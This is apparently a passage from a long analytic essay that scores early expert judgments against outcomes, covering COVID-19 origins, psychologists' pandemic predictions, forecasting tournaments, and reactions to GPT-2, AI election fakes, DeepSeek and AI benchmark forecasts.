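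Official bodies disagree about where the virus came from. In January 2025 the CIA joined the FBI and the US Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory origin, but with low confidence, while several other American agencies still favoured a natural one. In April the White House replaced a government website on COVID-19 with a page promoting the laboratory theory. In June the WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked the group to remove their names from the report.

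The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists for a report published in 2024. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident a 21% chance. The survey can't settle who was right, because the specialists may share the same mistakes. But if informed people still gave a laboratory accident about a one in five chance after four years of research, it was premature to call every version of it implausible after three months, even if a natural origin is eventually proved.

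It is still not known whether the early judgment about the virus's origin was right. The WHO's advisers had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about research and safety at the city's laboratories. China had not provided this material when the advisers reported in 2025.

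## Psychologists' predictions of how the pandemic would change society

In the spring of 2020, journalists asked psychologists how lockdowns, isolation and fear of infection would affect people. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues collected some of the answers and then tested the accuracy of such judgments in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments* (2023). They searched 1.8 million online news texts from 20 English-speaking countries and found 169 articles from mid-March to mid-May in which academic psychologists commented on the pandemic. The articles contained 719 judgments by 213 psychologists. About 28% of the judgments were predictions, and the rest were observations about effects the pandemic was already having.

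The psychologists were speaking outside their own field in 27% of the judgments, and 47% of the judgments came without any justification. When they gave a reason, they usually pointed to current events, such as people hoarding toilet paper, and only 21% of the reasons referred to research. Reporters may have cut some references to research, but psychologists who wrote their own opinion pieces cited it about as rarely.

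The public expects a good deal from psychologists' predictions. In March 2021, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 203 Americans how accurately ten groups could predict the pandemic's effects on things like depression, loneliness and violence. Respondents ranked psychologists and public health scientists near the top, and politicians below the average American.

Some eminent scholars were more cautious than the psychologists in the newspapers. *Expert Predictions of Societal Change* (Grossmann, Twardus and colleagues, 2021) analysed interviews with more than 50 leading social and behavioural scientists for the World After COVID project. Many said they were uncertain, and half described both good and bad sides of the same change. They agreed on only a few themes, such as a greater appreciation of social connection and more political conflict. Predictions that a change will have both good and bad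 sides are hard to prove wrong, so the interviews have not been scored for accuracy.

### Which way would things change?

Hutcherson and colleagues surveyed other scientists rather than checking whether the 719 published judgments were right. They surveyed 401 in early April 2020 and 316 about a month later. About four-fifths were psychologists, and most of the others worked in neighbouring fields such as economics and sociology. Each participant used a slider from −50% to +50% to predict how various features of American society would change over six months, one year and two years. The researchers later found good national data on ten topics at six months and five at twelve months.

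Their main measure was directional accuracy, the share of predictions that were right about whether something would rise or fall. They chose it because psychological theories usually predict the direction of a change, such as more violence under stress, but not its size. By this measure the scientists were right 50.5% of the time at six months, about as often as a coin toss, and 35.1% of the time at twelve months.

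| Topic | Right at six months | Right at twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarisation | 73% | No data |
| Trust in other people | 61% | No data |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditional values | 50% | No data |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | No data |
| Individualism | 35% | No data |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | No data |
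| Birth rate | No data | 54% |

On several topics, the scientists largely agreed with one another, and the majority was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Their scores therefore varied by topic around an average of 50.5%, whereas random guessing would have produced a score close to 50% on every topic. Most expected depression to rise and life satisfaction to fall, but in Hutcherson and colleagues' data both had risen by October.

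Even when scientists got the direction right, they usually expected too large a change. Of their four clear successes at six months, charitable giving was the only one where they did not significantly overestimate the change.

A sample of 394 American laypeople, surveyed in the same weeks as the second group of scientists, did about as well as they did at six months. The main difference was that the scientists were less confident. In both groups, more confident people were somewhat more likely to get the direction of change right, but they also exaggerated its size more.

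### Looking back after six months

The scientists might have understood how a pandemic affects people but failed to foresee particular events, such as a new wave of infections or a change in policy. If so, they should have judged the changes much more accurately once those events had happened. To test this, in late October and early November 2020 Hutcherson and colleagues asked 270 scientists and 411 laypeople what had changed since the end of April.

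The scientists were right 51.9% of the time, only slightly more often than those who had made forecasts in the spring. They went wrong on the same topics as before, and an even larger share got the direction wrong on those topics, partly because the answers had become more extreme. Stubbornness about earlier forecasts can't explain this, because 88% of these scientists had not taken part in the spring surveys. The laypeople had improved at least as much as the scientists.

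Living through the six months helped so little partly because few of the national figures had been published yet, so most participants didn't know the outcome. They had to judge how 330 million people had changed from their own lives and the news.

A person's own circle is too small to reveal most changes in a national average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of Americans with symptoms of depression rises from 25% to 28%. Someone who knows 40 people well would see about one more person with symptoms on average, but chance alone makes the number vary by two or three between circles of that size. People who can't see a change have to infer it from their ideas about what pandemics do. The forecasts in the spring had come from the same ideas, so it is unsurprising that both sets of answers contained the same mistakes.

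Scientists said they had relied on news reports for 45% of their judgments and on vivid personal experience for 30%, and laypeople gave similar figures. Judgments that drew on the news were less accurate than others, while those that drew on personal experience were more accurate. This is only a correlation, but it may be because reporters have more reason to write about people who are struggling than about those who are coping.

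Another difficulty was that the question was about change since the end of April 2020, when the pandemic had already disrupted American life for weeks. In Gallup's polls that month, Americans rated their lives about as badly as they had in the 2008 financial crisis. Someone who said in October that the pandemic had made people less satisfied may have been right compared with 2019, but some of the early shock had worn off since April.

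A later study from the same research group suggests that this confusion was common. In *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times*, Diep (2025) analysed answers from 644 Americans who had estimated in April 2021 how society had changed in the six months and the year after April 2020. They got the direction of change right 49.4% of the time. They did especially badly on unemployment and deaths, for which the government published figures throughout. Unemployment fell by more than half between April and October 2020, yet most participants thought it had risen. April had been the worst month for jobs since the Great Depression, so these people were probably comparing the present with life before the pandemic.

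Diep's result also shows that a lack of published data is only part of the explanation. People could have looked up the unemployment rate, but few follow such figures closely enough to remember what they were a year earlier. Accuracy was higher among participants who spent longer on their estimates, but not among those who knew more general facts.

Hutcherson and colleagues considered whether the forecasts had failed because policymakers heeded psychologists' warnings and prevented the harm. They replied that, if so, the scientists would have reported milder changes in the autumn, but they reported more extreme ones. This reply is weak because it works only if scientists could perceive how much harm had occurred, and the study's own results suggest that they could not. A better reply is that participants, like the people who forecast COVID-19 deaths, had to allow for policymakers' response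 in their predictions.

### Forecasting with data

Scientists who take their time and study past trends might make more accurate predictions than those who answer a short survey. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested this in two tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo who had also worked on the surveys, led the project.

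Teams could choose which of 12 sets of monthly American figures to predict. Three, for life satisfaction, positive feelings and negative feelings, came from the language of Twitter posts. Another three tracked support for each of the two main parties, and political polarisation. The other six measured bias about Asian Americans, African Americans, and women and careers, each through both direct questions and a reaction-time test.

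For the first tournament, 86 teams received data from January 2017 to March 2020 and made forecasts for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The second tournament was in November 2020. Its 120 teams received data through September and forecast the remaining six months. Some teams were new, and others were returning and could revise their earlier forecasts.

The organisers scored each set of forecasts by its mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

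MASE = average size of the forecast errors / average month-to-month change in the past data

If support for a party usually moves by half a point a month and a team's forecasts miss by two points on average, its MASE is 4. Dividing by the usual monthly change makes steady and volatile series comparable. In the first tournament, the average score ranged from about 1 on the easiest series to nearly 6 on the hardest. A score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts were poor, because the pandemic moved many of the series more than usual and the teams were forecasting up to a year ahead.

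The organisers therefore also compared the teams with three simple statistical methods that used no knowledge of psychology. One predicted the average of past values, and another extended a straight line through past data. The third, a random walk, started from the latest value and added random changes like those of previous months.

In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 series, the one based on direct questions about women and careers. In the second, they did so on five, all concerning racial or gender bias. On political polarisation in that tournament, the straight-line forecast had about half the scientists' error.

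Beating all three methods is a hard test, since nobody could know beforehand which would work best on a given series. When the organisers instead compared the scientists with the average of the three methods, the scientists predicted more accurately on three series in the first tournament and seven in the second. This suggests they had some skill, but a policymaker could often have done as well by using simple methods in a spreadsheet.

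The organisers also gave 802 American laypeople the same data they had given the first group of teams. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the laypeople. They did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and both measures of gender bias, and about the same on the other eight series.

In the first tournament, the scientists' errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six, although forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. Many teams had started from the latest available figures, from just before or at the very start of the pandemic. Several series then moved sharply in the summer of 2020 and drifted back towards their old levels in the winter, which brought them closer to the forecasts.

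Teams that entered both tournaments predicted November to April more accurately in the autumn, when they had newer data, than they had in the spring. Their average error (MASE) for those months fell from 2.54 to 1.99. They had also seen how their first forecasts compared with the outcomes, but their revised forecasts were no more accurate than those of new teams. The newer data therefore seem to have helped more than the feedback.

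### What the better teams had in common

In both tournaments, forecasts that included a statistical analysis of past data had smaller errors than the roughly 40% that relied on theory or intuition alone. In the first tournament, only the forecasts with such an analysis were significantly better than laypeople's.

Among teams that used statistics, simpler models did better than complicated ones. Adding more variables did not help, and neither did including the expected course of the pandemic. A complicated model can fit the chance fluctuations of the past few years and project them into the future. A model that includes the pandemic also depends on a forecast of infections and an estimate of how they affect, say, racial bias, and an error in either carries over to the prediction.

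Teams that combined several disciplines were more accurate, as were those whose members had entered forecasting tournaments before or published research on the topic. Teams' confidence in their forecasts and in their own expertise did not predict their accuracy.

### Did expertise on the topic help?

In the tournaments, teams with publications on a topic forecast it more accurately. But in the surveys, Hutcherson and colleagues found that scientists were no more accurate on topics where they claimed expertise, whether predicting or looking back. Graduate students did as well as professors, and slightly better on a few topics.

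The results differ partly because the researchers measured expertise differently. In the surveys, scientists reported whether they had expertise or training on a topic, while the tournament result is based on whether anyone on a team had researched or published on it. The tournament teams also rated their own expertise, but those ratings did not predict accuracy, which is consistent with the survey results.

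The tasks also differed. A researcher who has published on racial bias may know how a particular measure changes from month to month. That knowledge is more useful for forecasting the measure's exact level from three years of data than for giving an estimate on a slider in a few minutes. But the tournaments can't show that knowledge of the topic made the difference, because teams chose which topics to forecast, and scientists who publish on a topic may simply be better at handling its data.

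The advantage was also tiny, with publications on the topic accounting for about 0.7% of the variation in accuracy after allowing for the teams' other features. The tournaments could detect an effect of that size because they had 905 forecasts of exact monthly values, but a survey that recorded only whether each prediction got the direction of change right could easily miss it.

The researchers have described the finding in different ways. Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum wrote in *The limits of expert judgment* (2023), an article for general readers, that an expert in depression, for example, was better at predicting trends in depression. This is a poor example because depression was not among the 12 tournament series, and the surveys that did include it found no general benefit from expertise. The safer reading comes from a later review by several of the same researchers, *When expert predictions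 fail* (2024), which concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that expertise on a topic improves predictions of social change.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The survey's average accuracy of 50.5% has a margin of error of less than two points either way, but that margin reflects the number of scientists, not the number of topics. Accuracy ranged from 13% to 89% across the ten topics, so a different ten could easily have produced a different average. If these ten were a random sample of possible topics, the margin would be about 17 points either way. They weren't chosen at random, because the researchers needed topics with good data and a reason to expect change. Hutcherson and colleagues acknowledge that a larger or different set might have given another result, although they see no clear reason why scientists would have done better on it.

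Scoring only the direction of a change makes this problem worse, because a tiny change counts as much as a large one. Hutcherson and colleagues' data showed life satisfaction rising between April and October 2020, but Diep, using a Gallup series, found a fall of 0.3%, practically no change. Scoring the scientists' answers against Diep's figure would raise their accuracy on life satisfaction from 13% to as much as 87%, and their overall accuracy at six months from 50.5% to about 59%.

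The result at twelve months is even more fragile. Only 9% of the scientists' predictions about depression matched the data that Hutcherson and colleagues used, but by Diep's figures, depression was 4% higher in April 2021 than a year earlier. Reversing the depression score alone would raise overall accuracy at twelve months from 35% to about 60%. Diep's figures are not necessarily better, and one of them, a 457% rise in charitable giving over a year, is hard to believe. But the conclusion is still uncertain, because it depends on which survey is used.

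Psychologists and laypeople gave similar answers, so they would get similar scores whichever data the researchers used. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that psychologists had no advantage over the public than that their predictions were worthless.

Both projects used only American data, although some participants lived elsewhere and might have known less about the United States. In the tournaments, teams with American members were not significantly more accurate. Whether psychologists would predict changes in other countries more accurately is unknown.

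Another objection is that the surveys asked for quick answers. In an interview with Kara-Yakoubian (2023), *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change*, Grossmann called the predictions "off-the-cuff" and noted that the surveys did not test scientists who work in groups or build formal models. The tournaments did test such scientists, and he considered the results similarly disappointing. Quick answers are also reasonably close to what psychologists tell reporters. However, the psychologists quoted in newspapers were not the ones surveyed, and nobody has scored the roughly 200 predictions published in those newspapers.

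These results do not show that people generally fail to notice social change. Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed three studies in which 2,236 Americans estimated how public opinion had shifted over several decades on questions such as spanking and gay marriage. Among those who thought an opinion had changed, 70% on average got the direction right, and the share was typically much higher where the change had been large. The figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy because it leaves out those who answered "no change". Even so, people have many chances to notice a change that continues for thirty years, while a six-month change during a crisis may reverse before anyone notices it.

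Slow changes are also easier to forecast. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* describes forecasts, registered in advance, of American opinion on 60 moral questions in 2021. The forecasts relied on a theory that an opinion gains ground when arguments about harm and fairness support it better than they support the opposing view. Despite the pandemic, their average squared error was about 9% lower than that of a simple benchmark. Extending past trends worked equally well, so the theory helped explain the direction of change but did not make the forecasts more accurate.

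## First reactions to advances in AI since 2019

Researchers could compare psychologists' pandemic predictions with national statistics within a year. Reactions to new AI systems are harder to score because they often mix judgments of capability, harm and economic effect. A test may settle within months what a system can do, but harm also depends on who misuses the system and how everybody else responds, and economic effect depends on what people will pay for. The four episodes below began between 2019 and 2025, so some of the verdicts may change.

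### The GPT-2 text generator

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted as the program learns, and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern about misuse, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and abusive posts on social media.

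According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, press coverage soon suggested that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI was more tentative. It called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

The quality of GPT-2's text surprised even people who had built similar systems. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay by a former OpenAI intern, describes searching the output of a dialogue program in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. A little over two years later, GPT-2 could write a coherent story about English-speaking unicorns. OpenAI acknowledged that the program gave reasonable results about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes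 described fires burning under water.

Critics mostly disputed the danger and objected to the publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil-liberties group that Barlow had co-founded, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. *The Gradient* published an appeal for full release and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The reply acknowledged that Photoshop had already made it possible to fake pictures, but argued that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The day after the announcement, the teaching group fast.ai posted *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for release but did not claim to know the right answer.

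OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. Two recent graduates of Brown University put their copy online that month. But OpenAI's six-month review records that the company Hugging Face declined to release the large model, and that the makers of GROVER, a similar system, held back its larger versions.

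When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported that its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for a version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter version, so the full model added little risk of deception. Another partner had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

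| OpenAI's judgment in 2019 | Kind | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data and computing power would improve performance | Capability | Larger successors did far better | Held |
| Similar systems could become writing assistants and better dialogue agents | Capability | ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on human feedback, appeared in 2022 | Held |
| Detection would become harder as models grew | Capability | OpenAI withdrew a later detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy | Held |
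| People could use GPT-2 for fake news, spam and impersonation | Harm | Tests showed it was possible, but few cases came to light | Unscored |
| Misuse would become likelier as the text improved | Harm | In 2024 OpenAI reported covert influence campaigns that used its newer models | Held |

The fourth judgment is unscored because OpenAI gave no estimate of how much misuse to expect. Anyone who read it as a forecast of widespread harm from GPT-2 overestimated the harm. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is a weak explanation for the lack of such harm, because a copy was public from August 2019 and the original from November, and widespread misuse did not follow.

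GPT-2 could do one of the things OpenAI feared. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used it to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the officials what he had done. Few people seem to have wanted to use the model that way, however.

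Detection would also have been a poor safeguard. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of GPT-2's text, which OpenAI thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. Like the diplomats' markings, it would also have raised mostly false alarms if its target was rare. For example, if machines wrote 1% of comments and the detector mistakenly flagged 5% of human ones, only 16% of its alarms would be correct.

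The lack of a terrible outcome does not show that OpenAI was foolish to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model. In February 2019, OpenAI did not know how people would use it, and the delay held up outside researchers by nine months at most. But OpenAI also offered little evidence at the time that the model was dangerous, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation's criticism was fair whatever happened later.

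### Fakes in the elections of 2024

By 2023, AI could produce convincing pictures and voices as well as text, and more than sixty countries were due to hold national elections the following year. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in June 2023 that the 2024 elections would be a mess because social media companies were not protecting people from AI-generated falsehoods. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that he was worried about AI that could persuade voters one at a time in conversation. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war.

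The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not bring a flood of effective misinformation. They argued that AI makes it easier to write a false story but not to get people to read it. After the American election, they checked this prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using *WIRED* magazine's list of political uses of AI around the world.

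Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid reprisals from the government. For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, whose collection of falsehoods about the American election contained about seven times as many examples of ordinary edited or mislabelled material as AI fakes.

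The best-known fake of 2024 was a phone message in January that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The man who made it said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false stories before the election, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes.

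Findings in Europe were similar. Vice reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain found only 27 AI-made items that spread widely around the European elections, and almost no evidence that they affected the results. Most people who saw the items already agreed with them.

Romania offers the strongest evidence that the warnings were at least partly right. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, citing online manipulation and mentioning artificial intelligence among the methods. But the intelligence reports the government released mainly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers on TikTok. Schmidt's fear that social media would disrupt an election came true there, though AI fakes do not seem to have been the main reason.

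Schmidt's prediction was therefore wrong as a general description of the year. The World Economic Forum's ranking can't be scored, because it covered every kind of misinformation and nobody has a common scale for comparing misinformation with extreme weather. Commentators who made claims definite enough to check overestimated the harm AI fakes would do in 2024.

The evidence for this has gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own prediction, and they did the classifying and costing themselves. They acknowledge that their list may be short because it is incomplete, although a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period has only 133 entries. Such lists miss most private messages and don't show how the fakes affected their audiences. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist, told PolitiFact that deepfakes did seem to stir hostility between the parties, which could matter even if it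 changed no votes.

The cost argument is also weaker when a campaign wants many different fakes. If a fake costs $200 without AI and $1 with it, the campaign saves only $199 on a single fake, but nearly $2 million on a different one for each of 10,000 voters. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the sender still has to reach those voters and find them willing to believe the message.

Counts of fake pictures and recordings hardly test Altman's worry about persuasion in conversation. Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is large for political persuasion. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign may struggle to get voters to do so. Altman looks right about chatbots' ability to persuade, but their effect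 on real elections is still unknown.

The warnings may also have prevented some harm. American regulators ruled in February 2024 that existing law covered AI voices in unsolicited calls, and twenty technology companies promised that month to act against deceptive election content. However, ordinary fakes remained common, and anyone could make an AI fake with freely available software. Precautions therefore probably do not explain most of the gap between what people feared and what happened.

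The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* discusses how exaggerated warnings may distract people from other harms, lead to poor policy, and reduce trust in democracy.

### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model designed for mathematics, logic and programming, on January 20, 2025. R1 appeared to rival the best American models, although DeepSeek said it had used far fewer chips. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, fell by 17%. Its market value fell by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025).

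Investors sold Nvidia shares because they thought that if AI companies could build good models with fewer chips, they would buy fewer. Javier Correonero, an analyst at Morningstar, wrote that DeepSeek had challenged the usual assumptions about the cost of training and running AI. His colleague Dave Sekera said people were "selling first and will ask questions later" (Axios, *Nvidia shares plunge as DeepSeek promises new AI path*, 2025).

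Others expected cheaper AI to increase demand. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, who wrote that "the markets are getting it wrong". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, pointed to the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that people tended to use more of a resource in total when technology made its use more efficient.

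Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose each task needs *k* times less computing power and its price falls by the same factor. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, people will run *k*^*e* times as many tasks, so

new demand for computing / old demand = *k*^(*e* − 1)

Total demand rises if *e*, the elasticity of demand for AI, is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. A tenfold saving halves total demand if *e* is 0.7 and doubles it if *e* is 1.3. Nobody knew *e* in January 2025, so both predictions were reasonable in principle.

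Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein noted that the cost of the leading models was already rising about tenfold a year, so a tenfold saving would offset only about a year's growth. They expected users to use any computing capacity that became available. UBS's *Brace for tech volatility amid DeepSeek concerns* also concluded that DeepSeek's success would not derail the growth of AI. Kahn added that models like R1 give better answers when they use more computing power on each question, so they need chips after training too.

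The investment firm DPAM made one of the few dated statements on the other side. It wrote that chipmakers had already sold their production for the next 12 months, but that for a period in 2026 or 2027, demand for training might slow faster than demand for running models grew.

So far, demand for chips has grown rapidly. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centre sales, which include most AI chips. Its revenue was $57.0 billion a year earlier and $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash. The claim that cheaper models would soon cut demand for chips was wrong, and its supporters underestimated how much AI companies would spend. DPAM's forecast has not come true in 2026, but DPAM said only that such a period was possible, and 2027 has not begun.

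Nadella and Gelsinger were right about demand, but not necessarily about the reason. The Jevons paradox applies only if lower costs caused the extra use. AI companies might have bought just as many chips if DeepSeek had never published R1, since they were already planning large data centres and competing to build better models. Revenue figures can't settle this because they don't show what the companies would have bought if costs had not fallen.

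The fall in Nvidia's share price can't be scored like a forecast of demand. A 17% fall would make sense if investors newly saw a one in six chance that Nvidia would become worthless and had not otherwise changed their views. They could still think growth was much more likely than decline.

Nvidia's shares have since fallen despite the growth in its sales. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, reports that by November 20, 2026 they had dropped by about 40% in a month and lost almost a year and a half of gains. The company was in a management crisis, and US regulators were examining its accounts. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. To erase the growth in revenue since DeepSeek's release, it would have to find that about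 two thirds of the latest quarter's revenue was not real. A more serious uncertainty is whether the companies that bought the chips will earn enough from them. If they do not, people may conclude that the investors who sold in January 2025 were right to doubt the boom but expected it to end too soon.

Some statements about the technology were wrong when they were made, and others remain unsettled. Kahn wrote that R1 could run on a laptop, but only much smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from it could. Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek secretly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful chips, but nobody has publicly established this. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that American limits on chip exports had pushed Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied that a company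 with more chips would still have an advantage. Both could be right, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have done without the limits.

### The tournament of 2022

None of the people quoted so far gave probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, asked for probabilities in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in fields such as AI, climate and biosecurity, as well as "superforecasters", generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute scored the 38 that had been settled by mid-2025.

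Four of these concerned tests of AI. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The fourth was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

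| Test | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI's capabilities, and the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The typical specialist had expected this in 2030 and the typical superforecaster in 2035.

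The Olympiad result is a single event, so it does not show on its own that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. The four results together amount to little more than one test, as with the disease modellers' five ranges for one death toll, because the same advances in language models improved performance on all four questions. The chance of all four results would be about 1 in 500 under the specialists' stated probabilities and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', but only if the results were independent.

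Forecasters also underestimated AI in an earlier experiment. In August 2021, professional forecasters working for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be about 13% the following June, but it was 50%. People sometimes overestimate AI too. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla cars would be able to work as driverless taxis in 2020, but none could.

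The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists.

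Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about climate technology, which did not. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI specialists had special insight into AI, because specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

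*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or figures that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI tests. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

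The participants disagreed most about harm, which the settled questions barely address. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

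The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions already settled and their estimates of long-term risks, so the specialists' better forecasts on the AI tests are not a strong reason to trust their estimate of the danger. The next group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

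## What set apart the judgments that lasted

The seven cases contain enough successes and failures to suggest what the better early judgments had in common. The table lists fifteen judgments, at least one from each case. Where forecasters gave one probability for one event, the last column records only whether the event happened.

| Judgment | Kind of claim | Speaker's field | Stated confidence | Basis given | Verdict |
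|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Shah is stronger at home than at any time in 26 years (1977) | What is happening | Diplomacy | None | Comparison with his earlier years | Failed |
| 100 million Americans will be online by 2000 (1992) | Size | Network engineering | None | Unknown | Held |
| People will not soon buy books online (1995) | Use | Astronomy | None | The internet as he found it | Failed |
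| The internet's growth will slow drastically (1998) | Size | Economics | None | A flaw in Metcalfe's law | Failed |
| The internet will push people to extremes (2008) | Social effect | Digital strategy | Very confident | Research on online quarrels | Held |
| About 30,000 people in Britain will die of COVID-19 in 2020 | Size | Statistics, modelling, medicine | 75% ranges | Unknown | Failed |
| More than 250,000 Americans will die of it in 2020 | Size | Disease modelling | 45% | Pooled personal estimates | It happened |
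| Infections will rebound when restrictions ease (2020) | Mechanism | Epidemiology | None | Simulation | Held |
| COVID-19 is not airborne (2020) | Mechanism | Public health | Stated as fact | No airborne cases in Chinese reports | Failed |
| COVID-19 spreads through the air (2020) | Mechanism | Aerosol physics | Unknown | How small particles behave | Held |
| No laboratory origin is plausible (2020) | Origin | Biology | High | The virus's genome | Unsettled |
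| Americans' life satisfaction will fall within six months (2020) | Social effect | Mostly psychology | Varied | Unknown | Depends on the survey |
| More data and computing will improve language models (2019) | Capability | AI | None | Results from models of several sizes | Held |
| AI will reach the gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022) | Capability | General forecasting | 2.3% | Unknown | It happened |
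| AI falsehoods will make the 2024 elections a mess (2023) | Social effect | Technology business | None | Weak protection by social media companies | Failed |

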